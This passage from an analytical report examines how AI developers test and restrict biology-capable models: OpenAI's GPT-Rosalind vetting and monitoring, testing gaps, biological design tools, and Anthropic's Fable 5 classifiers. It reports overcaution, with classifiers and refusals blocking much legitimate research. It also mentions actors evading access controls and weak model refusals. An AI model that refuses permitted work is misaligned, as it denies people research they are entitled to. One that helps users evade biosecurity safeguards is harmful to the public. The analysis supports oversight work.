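As a rough calculation, suppose an employee is working on a harmful project and monitoring after the fact has a 5% chance of flagging each question, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag in 40 questions is about 87%. On average, the first flag comes at the twentieth question, when the employee already has nineteen answers. A blocking classifier with the same 5% chance would also have let those nineteen through, and its only immediate advantage is that it withholds the twentieth.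 For a long project, how quickly someone reviews the account may therefore matter more than whether the system blocks single answers.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that each question has an independent chance of raising suspicion. If every question looks like normal drug research, the fortieth may be no more likely to raise suspicion than the first.

### What the card reports about red-teaming

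The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card reports no red-teaming of the vetting. It doesn't describe any test in which testers posed as applicants to find out how many OpenAI would approve, played a dishonest employee at an approved company, or followed a research project over several weeks to see whether the monitoring would detect a change of purpose. OpenAI may have done some of this privately. The card does report that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan and found that it reduced the risk of severe harm sufficiently.

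OpenAI publishes more of this kind of evidence for its general models. Its card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on two sorts of jailbreak test, one using a fixed set of attacks and one using attacks that extend over several turns of conversation. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card has neither. It leaves out results from outside biology because the model resembles GPT-5.5 there and received the same safety training. That is reasonable for most subjects, but biology is the one area where OpenAI deliberately changed the model's refusals, so earlier jailbreak results for GPT-5.5 are least informative there.

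Jailbreaks probably matter less for this product, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would already answer most of the questions that a public chatbot's protections block. The obstacle is getting an account. The equivalent of a jailbreak test would therefore be a test of the vetting and of the customer's own controls. It could measure the share of unsuitable applicants who gained approval, or the number of days before someone noticed misuse. The card does not include such figures or the number of organisations that OpenAI had turned down.

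### GPT-Rosalind-6: the same model with a different boundary

GPT-Rosalind-6 is a simpler product than its predecessor. OpenAI made it from GPT-6 Astra without additional training data or tuning, so its biggest improvements over version 5.5 came from general progress.

According to company results reported by Infobae, scores rose between the two versions from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomic analysis, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks from practising scientists. By comparison, the extra biological training that produced version 5.5 had added 2.4 percentage points in medicinal chemistry and 1.2 in genomics over GPT-5.5. The scores for version 5.5 differ somewhat from those OpenAI published in June, so the tests or settings have probably changed. OpenAI also used the largest reasoning budget it had tried, and its set-up for genomics differed from the one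 customers get. Even so, the gap between the two sets of gains is much too large for these differences to reverse it.

In November, OpenAI presented protein design as a general ability of its GPT-6 models rather than a speciality of the Rosalind line. This makes it harder to think of drug research as a separate branch of AI with separate risks.

On the biorisk knowledge test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8% of questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. Descriptions of GPT-Rosalind-6 as less restrictive are therefore correct in comparison with Astra. Compared with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it is more capable but refused about five times as many questions. Since the questions concern the creation of biological threats, this doesn't necessarily mean that it refused more requests about ordinary research.

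GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra have identical weights, so their scores help estimate how many of the questions Astra refused it could have answered correctly. With no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and Astra 63.3%. Astra scored 15 percentage points lower and refused about 20 points more often, which suggests that the model would have answered roughly three-quarters of those extra refused questions correctly. The estimate is rough because each score is based on the most frequent of 32 answers and the refusal rate may not be. It is still some evidence against the idea that a model refuses mostly questions it can't answer.

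OpenAI kept the model at High partly because of its refusal-adjusted score of 85.0%. It cautions that these evaluations measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine a model's ability to cause biological harm.

OpenAI kept the eligibility rules from version 5.5. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions. This rule seems intended mainly to catch mistakes, but it would also mean that someone outside a harmful project sees its results, provided that the reviewer wasn't part of it.

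### Who gets access, and what changes for them

Trusted access is meant for biology that is too risky to open to everyone but too useful to withhold from scientists. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes how the evaluator applies this idea to the 542 questions in its refusal test, which experts sorted into three groups. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict the narrow group of highest-risk topics, let verified researchers ask about potentially risky biomedical topics, and let everyone ask about benign biology, including topics close to the boundary with risky ones.

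Under this scheme, an ideal model for vetted scientists would refuse the first group and answer the other two. GPT-Rosalind-6's 9.4% refusal rate doesn't show whether it does this, because the refused questions could be exactly the ones that nobody should get answered, or a mixture that includes work the customer bought the model to do.

OpenAI has several access programmes, which differ in who can join and which model they offer. Its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers for GPT-Rosalind. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reading the literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses version 5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work and includes a model named GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which appears to be GPT-Rosalind-6. Discovery customers need a further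 review to move to the Research tier.

The June card's account of version 5.5 may not fully apply to the Discovery tier, because that tier has its own safeguards and OpenAI doesn't explain whether they include blocking. It's also unclear which tier our antibody researcher would need. Planning an experiment belongs to Discovery, but redesigning a protein might count as frontier work, and her employer would find out only by applying.

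A third programme covers OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists the approved purposes, which range from developing vaccines and analysing genomes to regulatory compliance and supervised teaching. They also include "life-sciences diligence", presumably the checks investors make before funding a biotechnology company. The customer must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insiders and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

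These are sensible duties, and the named person gives OpenAI someone to call. But OpenAI relies on customers to report problems, and a customer who reports one may lose access. The contract partly offsets this, because a customer must compensate OpenAI if use that breaks the terms leads to claims from third parties.

The Biodefense programme gives people who prepare for outbreaks and attacks access to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (29 May 2026) that, as AI becomes more capable in biology, the institutions that prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need equally powerful tools. Academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and small or medium-sized teams can apply, and OpenAI covers the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*. A separate track serves selected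 US and allied government agencies.

A model with ordinary refusals would be of limited use to these groups, as some of their work shows. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reports that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using the model to speed up vaccine development, including for an Ebola outbreak in central Africa caused by a strain with no licensed vaccine. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it in a system that screens altered enzymes, partly to characterise biological threats, which requires asking what makes them dangerous. The programme therefore offers a permissive model to people whose legitimate questions can look most like an attacker's, so preventing misuse depends more on the checks on the organisation and its staff.

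| OpenAI programme | Who qualifies | What changes | What OpenAI monitors or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass the review for frontier work | Access to GPT-6 Rosalind Research and the Research version of 5.5 | Use that doesn't fit the approved purpose; internal use only |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations approved for everyday research | Access to version 5.5 with separate safeguards | Stricter monitoring than in Research; internal use only |
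| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verifiable biology purpose | Use of general models for approved professional biology | Insider controls, a named lead and reports of misuse within 24 hours |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers and selected government partners | Sponsored access for developers, and access to GPT-Rosalind for government work | Vetting, with government uses limited to approved defensive and public-health work |

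In all four programmes, OpenAI mainly assesses organisations and leaves much of the decision about individuals to the customer. WashU IT, the computing service of Washington University in St. Louis, has announced access for the university's research community in a dedicated workspace, with guidance on responsible use for those who receive it. A university has thousands of researchers, from virologists to students on short projects, and knows far more about them than OpenAI could. But the safeguard then depends partly on the university's own controls, which will vary between institutions. OpenAI also sets some limits itself. Its separate academic plan for laboratories at US universities doesn't include access to the API (the interface through which a customer's software can use the model), and an approval doesn't cover every department with a university email address.

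OpenAI also forbids customers from building GPT-Rosalind into products for outside users. Without that rule, one approved company could offer the permissive model to unvetted people.

### Anthropic's different route

Anthropic has mostly adapted its general models for scientists instead of selling a separate biological one. Claude for Life Sciences connects Claude to laboratory software and scientific databases. Anthropic vets users separately, through arrangements such as the Life Sciences Verification Program and the exemptions from real-time classifiers that it described in 2025. Its checks for those exemptions were similar to OpenAI's list. With an exemption, the antibody researcher would use the same model with fewer filters.

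Anthropic at first restricted access to the Claude Mythos model itself. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian account of an article in *TIME*, reports that both Mythos and GPT-Rosalind appeared in April 2026 without general access. An OpenAI spokesperson said trusted access lets the company give verified users more capable systems sooner while it manages the risk. Both companies set these limits voluntarily, so either could change who qualifies without asking a regulator.

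The two approaches have become more alike now that GPT-Rosalind-6 shares its weights with GPT-6 Astra. With version 5.5, testers had to ask whether additional training in biology had made the model more dangerous. Under the newer arrangements, the public and pharmaceutical companies use a model with the same underlying ability, so a developer can measure that ability once. Each combination of refusals, classifiers and customer checks needs separate testing. For a laboratory exempt from Anthropic's classifiers, the closest published guide is SecureBio's testing of OpenAI's models with the classifiers switched off, but that testing doesn't cover whether the right customers got the exemption.

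## Why biological research may be left out of testing

Companies rarely leave biology out of their tests altogether. More often, a company tests virology but not toxicity, or written advice but not laboratory work. Every safety framework that a frontier developer had published by September 2025 mentioned biological risk. No developer is clearly known to have announced that it keeps biology away from its red-teamers, but smaller developers get less scrutiny, and one may have done so without much notice.

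Some gaps in testing exist because frontier frameworks concentrate on the most severe risks. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum counts only "severe and large-scale catastrophic scenarios", such as someone making and releasing a biological weapon, when it describes safeguards against misuse. Ordinary drug research falls outside that definition unless a tester has reason to think the skill involved would transfer to a weapon. The industry openly gives this focus on severe risks as a reason. Most other explanations come from outside experts or are inferences about a company's motives, and a plausible inference isn't evidence that the company acted for that reason.

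### Developers that publish little

Anthropic's count of frameworks doesn't cover developers that have never published one. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers, including some whose safety work gets less attention, on a single kind of test. It lists a trial only for Anthropic, the one in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten members, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It lists "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI.

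A developer marked "None" may still have tested its models for biology. OpenAI had published an uplift study with 100 participants in 2024, so the institute was presumably counting only trials of more recent models, and OpenAI has published many other kinds of biological tests. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI may also have run cheaper tests, such as question sets. The comparison is more than a year old and doesn't include Mistral or Moonshot AI, so it can't support a claim about how any of these companies tests its current models. A critic would need the model's system card, or evidence that the developer hadn't published one.

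Missing information is more serious for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If a later test finds a dangerous capability in a hosted model, the developer can add a classifier or withdraw the model, but it can't do either for copies of an open-weight model that other people already have.

### Tests that would be dangerous to run

Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that it would be bad if AI could help someone build an influenza virus, and worse if the virus were new. But she argues that the most convincing test, a study to prove that AI could do this, is "often not possible or advisable because of clear biosafety concerns". Guerra is speaking as an outside expert, not explaining a company's own choices.

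Her argument is most persuasive for novel weapons, which OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 cover. To confirm beyond doubt that a model can design a dangerous new pathogen, someone would have to make it. Even a test without lab work might produce promising designs that someone could steal.

Most useful tests don't go nearly that far. The 322 questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test cover laboratory methods that could be used for good or harm, and SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. Developers can also publish a test's results without publishing all the test material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that a benchmark report include one example question, with dangerous details such as the name of the virus removed. The hazard is therefore a good reason to limit what a developer publishes, but only occasionally a reason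 not to run a test.

This explanation applies even less to pharmaceutical work. If a tester asks a model which of five antibodies binds most tightly to a tumour protein, the answer would be useful to a drug company. SecureBio's virology test also leaves out general molecular biology, but it does so because it concentrates on virology, and other tests can cover the rest.

Tests that use harmless substitutes leave some uncertainty that more of the same tests can't remove. A company could get excellent results from them and still be wrong about how its model would perform in a real attack. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways" and can't definitively predict misuse.

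A related explanation is that legal and security limits restrict testing. OpenAI has cited secrecy as a reason outsiders can't fully study nuclear risk. Applying that reason to biology is an inference, but it has some support. Governments restrict who may handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic also says governments know more than companies about the plans and intentions of potential attackers, so a private tester could design a careful test around the wrong attacker.

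These limits do more to restrict who can run a test than to prevent testing altogether. Anthropic has let the US and UK government institutes test models before release, and officials there can use knowledge they couldn't share with a contractor. Evaluators also don't need a security clearance to test whether a model can predict which drug candidates will damage the liver.

### Time, money and people

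Testers can fairly easily detect a model's new ability to break into computer systems, because they can try it out on a computer. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, told The Irish Times that detecting a comparable jump in biological ability would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

Short release schedules make the problem worse, although no company appears to have given them as a reason for leaving out biology. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release, which was too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's eight-week one.

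However, a company doesn't have to do all its testing in the last three weeks. OpenAI runs some risk evaluations while a model is still in training, to estimate its abilities early and regularly. Companies can also share the cost of slower work. In 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The results of such a study will usually be out of date for the newest model, but companies can use them to judge how far to trust the cheap tests they run on every model.

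Some laboratory work is also quicker than an uplift trial. To show that its GPT-6 models could design proteins, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of whether the proteins bound to their targets. Such tests take much less effort than observing novices for eight weeks, and they are closer to what a drug researcher does. The effort required therefore explains the shortage of trials with people better than it explains the lack of a test of molecular design.

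OpenAI has described a shortage of experts as a difficulty in testing. It says most expert red-teamers lack training in biological risk and may not recognise a harmful answer, while most biologists have little experience of exploiting a model's weaknesses. OpenAI consults both groups and pairs them up for its most sophisticated red-teaming. Pairing helps, but it uses two scarce specialists for one job. Anthropic apparently had few experts available for Claude Mythos 5.1 as well, since it may have relied on fewer than ten to judge the model's weapons risk.

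But not every test requires expertise in both biology and jailbreaking. If a company gives testers a version of the model without safeguards, a toxicologist who knows nothing about jailbreaks can judge whether its predictions are good. Drug companies employ many such people. The shortage that OpenAI describes is a convincing reason for limited red-teaming of biological safeguards, but a weaker one for gaps in capability evaluations.

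### Assuming the answer

A company that sells a model for writing software may see no reason to test it on biology, because none of its customers, and perhaps none of its staff, are biologists. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes a version of this argument on wider grounds. It recommends focusing on models developed or specially trained for biology instead of on every general-purpose model. Three of its authors worked at Cohere or its research arm and one at Mistral. Both companies develop general models, but the recommendation is not a policy of either.

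Anthropic replies that general models learn biology even if nobody intends them to, because their training data includes scientific papers, books and online discussions. Within a year, Claude went from below the expert baseline on SecureBio's virology test to comfortably above it, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 Pro outscored its biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, on virology and biological threats, which also suggests that a model's purpose is a poor guide to its biological ability.

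A model may not need to know much biology to be useful in biological research. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a general model can lower barriers without advancing the science, by helping people use existing biological tools. A good coding assistant can write much of the code these tools require, so a model that a software company built for coding might be useful in biology too.

If a small model does badly on a few inexpensive benchmarks, its developer can reasonably skip the expensive tests. That decision is based on the model's measured performance rather than on how the developer hoped people would use it.

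A company might also assume that an earlier model's results still hold, though this is another inference about motive. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the earlier result. If the last model was well below a threshold, assuming the same of the next one is risky because models can improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most published multiple-choice benchmarks of biological risk had quickly become saturated, with models scoring close to perfect. Models mostly scored below expert baselines in early 2023 and later clearly exceeded them, so a developer that relied on a 2023 result for two years would have badly underestimated its newer models.

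If a company's last model was already over the threshold, the company can keep its safeguards in place by assuming the next one is too. But it then knows less precisely how much more capable the new model is. This could matter a great deal for a model at OpenAI's High level, because the next threshold is Critical, and reaching it could stop development.

Old test results are least reliable for safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores on its refusal test can change from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers adjust the protections around a model after release, so a result may not hold for the same model a week later.

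### Restricted access and commercial pressure

If only vetted laboratories can use a model, testing how much it would help a novice may seem less important. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for vetting. The Irish Times quotes him as saying that pharmaceutical companies handle dangerous biological material all the time and have their own protocols, so "we can piggyback on those protocols". He was explaining why trusted access would suit the sciences, and didn't offer it as a reason to test less. The idea that vetting reduces the need for testing is an inference, but it would appeal to a company with a limited testing budget.

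The argument depends on the restrictions working. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December and August, Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic concluded that significant dual-use research was associated with state actors who "routinely evade our access controls", though it did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude.

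Anthropic responded by calling for better checks on accounts and institutions, so it still intended to restrict access. But if some capable users get past those checks, the company needs to know what the model could do for them. It also needs to know this to decide what to restrict. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cited its own capability tests as a reason for strong safeguards.

Outside observers also suspect commercial motives. Finding that a model is dangerous can be expensive, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safety process can mean delaying a release, limiting who may use a model or turning features off, "even if it disappoints users". Stelling and colleagues write that independent oversight helps to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries, but they found little of it in AI companies' policies. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving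 internal auditors. Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, so a company that skipped a test would not look unusually lax if all the others skipped it too.

Developers have a commercial incentive to leave out biological tests, but there is no public evidence that a company has dropped one to protect a product. Companies have also published results that were inconvenient for them. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High and still sells it to drug companies, so a worrying result doesn't necessarily stop a developer from selling a model. I suspect the commercial pressure is greater near the Critical threshold, where OpenAI's framework could require it to stop development. Most frameworks let the company choose its tests, so this pressure could also influence that choice without anyone deciding to hide a danger.

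### The sceptical case

A developer might also test less because it doubts that the danger is real. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues examined two ways AI might increase biological risk. A language model might help someone find information and plan an attack, or a specialised tool might help someone design a more harmful agent. They concluded that the evidence did not support the idea that models available at the time posed an immediate risk in either way.

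They reviewed four studies on information and planning. The classroom exercise at MIT had suggested that chatbots could help, but it had no group that used only the internet. Trials by RAND and OpenAI each had such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't give enough detail for readers to judge its significance. The first four rows of the table show these studies, and the last three show later ones.

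| Study | Participants | Internet-only comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise, 2023 | 9–12 students | No | Possible uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45, with varied expertise | Yes | No significant difference in attack plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100, half with biology PhDs | Yes | At most a mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |
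| Anthropic, Claude 4, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Yes | Much better plans with the model |
| Active Site, February 2026 | 153 novices in a laboratory | Yes | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | Novices at a computer | Yes | About four times as accurate with a model |

Peppin and colleagues also argue that getting information is only an early step in an attack, and that a person would still need materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release the agent. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no study that had measured how better information affected the later steps.

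The reviewers were similarly doubtful about specialised tools. Several studies had found that protein structures predicted by AlphaFold worked less well than experimentally measured ones in the software that drug designers use to fit molecules to targets. The predictions also ignored conditions such as temperature and acidity. Biological data is expensive to produce, and companies keep much of it private, so they expected these tools to improve more slowly and less predictably than other kinds of AI.

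The criticism of the early studies was fair, but a finding of no significant difference in a small trial is weak evidence that there is no difference. The four studies were also not fully independent of one another, because the consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in three of them. Deloitte, which graded Anthropic's later trial, had bought Gryphon in April 2024.

The later studies weaken the sceptics' case on planning and computer work. Anthropic's trial was small and run by the developer, but the result from Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The sceptics' case has held up better on laboratory work, because the Active Site trial found no clear benefit.

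Biological tools have improved more than the review suggested they might. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who used the models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete phage genomes and obtained 16 working viruses. Chan and colleagues also note that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental confirmation. Such a study would be dangerous to conduct and publish, so the argument is unlikely to be settled that way.

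*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The paper's examples of such guidance are good evidence of what information the models can provide, but weaker evidence of what would happen if an untrained person tried to follow it. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times in 2026 that scientists still had no consensus on the level of risk.

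The sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues is a weak reason for not testing. They warned readers not to treat it as a dismissal of the danger, and called for continued assessment of new models. They object to requiring tests that have no clear link to physical harm. A company that followed their advice would run better trials and pay more attention to models trained specifically on biological data.

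### Biological AI tools

Few developers of those specialised models report any safety testing. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Before release, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, such as a consultation with biosecurity experts, and 2.3% had an evaluation of whether they could perform a risky task. Frontier language models such as GPT-5.2 accounted for 68% of the models with evaluations, leaving about nine others.

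Epoch AI found safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other models it surveyed. Its earlier, smaller survey, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found safeguards in fewer than 3% of biological models.

The figures may be a little too low. An AI model extracted most of the information from published papers. Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard the model found, which removes false claims but doesn't recover safeguards it missed. A developer may also have run tests without mentioning them in the paper. Epoch AI has little information about models that pharmaceutical companies build for their own use, some of which may be among the most capable.

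Most of these tools probably don't need a large red-teaming exercise. Almost half are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, and many of them do one narrow job. A university group that trains a model to predict how well a drug binds to one enzyme could reasonably write only a short assessment. The difficulty is deciding which tools need more than that.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 state-of-the-art AI biological tools for dangerous capabilities in their Global Risk Index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were "Red" (high concern) and 15 were "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up). Several of the Red tools could help with tasks such as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. That ability is also valuable to vaccine makers, who want to know how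 a virus will change.

The remaining 29 tools, just over half, needed no immediate action. These proportions don't apply to biological tools in general, because the assessors chose the 57 for being advanced. RAND's summary also omits how many of the tools had safeguards. But it gives testers a manageable number of tools, 13, to start with.

Many of the tools are already public. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of those the index classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, which would be eight of the 13. The index showed no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. If developers had been holding back the riskier tools, those tools should have been harder to get.

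Money and habit probably explain much of why biological research is left out of testing. Universities produce most biological models, and a research group that publishes a tool alongside a paper rarely has a safety department. The available safety methods also suit language models better. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) points out that existing AI governance frameworks rely on measures such as content filters and refusals. A program that takes in one protein sequence and returns another has no conversation to moderate, and its user never states a purpose.

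Researchers from several American universities and Oxford are less forgiving. According to Bettelheim and Owens, they wrote in 2026 that AI developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments, and that other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate this. RAND is working on a calculator that would let developers enter a model's characteristics and get a rough estimate of its risk. It would cost a small laboratory very little to use, though RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. The estimate will depend on what the developer reports about the model, so it can't replace testing the model.

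### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

The developers of the genome model Evo 2 tried to prevent it from developing one dangerous ability by training it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that the model then performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans, as intended. The training data still included phages, which is why researchers could use the model to design them.

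Excluding data from training is attractive for an open-weight model because a user who downloads the model can't extract knowledge it never acquired, whereas they could delete a filter that checks its answers. Exclusion also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a user is honest.

However, a user can supply the missing knowledge. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on viral data, giving it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. The work required expertise and suitable data. Still, testers can't determine from the original model alone what a determined user could make of it. If the model is open-weight, they also need to try further training, which is more expensive than asking it questions.

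Evo 2's developers left some viruses out of its training data and also tested the model, though it is sometimes cited as an example of excluding data instead of testing. Epoch AI lists it among the few biology-specific models that had risk assessments and evaluations before release. The developers could hardly have known that the exclusion worked without measuring the model's performance on those viruses.

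Exclusion also affects legitimate users. A scientist designing an influenza vaccine gets the same poor predictions from Evo 2 as an attacker would, and she cannot apply for a better version because there is no trusted access programme. She would have to retrain the model herself or use another tool.

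## How safeguards sort biological research queries, and how often they err

Evo 2's developers withheld some knowledge about viruses from every user by leaving it out of the training data. A company that sells a general model usually keeps much more biology in the model and decides what to answer request by request. It has to decide quickly, often without knowing who is asking.

### The layers a query passes through

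Suppose the researcher who wants a tighter-binding antibody asks Claude Fable 5 her question on Anthropic's website. A classifier checks the question and everything else the model reads to answer it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, this includes files, search results, the model's memory and material from connected software. The classifier could therefore flag her question because of a toxicology paper she attached.

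Anthropic trains the classifier on examples prepared from a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution, describing what content to block and what to allow. The classifier can make mistakes because a rule is too broad or because it has learned a sensible rule badly. In either case, Anthropic has to retrain it to correct the mistake.

Fable 5 can still refuse a question that the classifier allows. But a model's own refusals can be weak without anyone noticing, as they were in the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

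If the classifier blocks the question, Opus 5 takes over in the same conversation, and the researcher sees a notice that the model has changed. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, so it may not answer either. The conversation stays with Opus 5 unless she switches back, but her original question is still part of the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. She can also turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses when a question is blocked. A laboratory whose software uses Fable 5 through the API gets no substitute answer unless its programmers have set one up.

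Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. It intends to block much of toxicology, so even if a toxicologist's legitimate questions are always blocked, most of those blocks are probably correct by Anthropic's rules. They are false positives only if the term covers every legitimate request that a safeguard stops.

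Account monitoring continues after the model has answered. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class, including traffic from businesses, for 30 days. It did this partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train new models on it.

### The case of Claude Fable 5

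Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers on earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it no longer trusted this approach because it was worried about well-resourced actors seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

One of its examples was a test on AAV, a virus used to carry gene therapies. The underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Anthropic thought the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, then the fallback model.

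Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, including the many who write software with Fable 5, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists trigger them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained in June that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions went to Opus 4.8. He still preferred the release to having Opus 4.8 answer everything, and he understood why Anthropic had prioritized avoiding missed attacks over avoiding false alarms. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

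The model soon became unavailable for a different reason when Anthropic temporarily suspended access to it. Harvey (2026), in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, reported its return on 2 July.

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. On 7 August, Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology would notice the change most.

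Much of the improvement came from a smaller safety margin, Anthropic's term for questions that are very likely harmless but close enough to dual-use research that it blocks them anyway. The margin was very wide at launch, and the August update narrowed it but did not remove it.

The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary, or how many harmful questions the new classifier missed. If the new classifier still catches nearly all the dual-use research, most of the fallbacks that disappeared must have been for questions that Anthropic itself considers harmless. By Anthropic's account, then, the original classifier was probably wrong most of the time it flagged a biology question.

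The update did little for professional researchers, because queries on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Opus 5. An October copy of the help page, which also covers Fable 5.1, adds drug design to the list and advises against using either model for professional biology. For Fable 5.1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. This matches the August figure, which suggests that it is the same improvement and not a second cut of the same size.

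The current model, Fable 5.2, appeared on 9 November. In Anthropic's early testing, it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two reductions are comparable, and Fable 5.1 started at the same rate as the August update, 100 biology fallbacks at launch would have fallen to 15 in August and nine in November. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. They still block most biology research tasks, which Opus 5 answers instead. Organisations that want more access can apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model.

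### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful queries are rare. Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 biology queries, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful queries and 9,999 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any rare danger.

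| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful queries | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 legitimate queries | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The classifier raises 10,094 alarms, of which only 95, or fewer than one in 100, are correct. If its developer cuts the false alarms by 85% without missing any more harmful queries, about 1,500 false alarms remain, and about 6% of all alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one legitimate query in 10,500.

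A single flag is therefore poor evidence about the user. If each query came from a different person, a company that closed every flagged account would lose about 16 legitimate users for each harmful one, even after the 85% cut. Fallback suits such weak evidence because a legitimate user still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. Closing an account or reporting someone to the authorities would need more evidence than one flag, such as a pattern over many queries or information about the customer.

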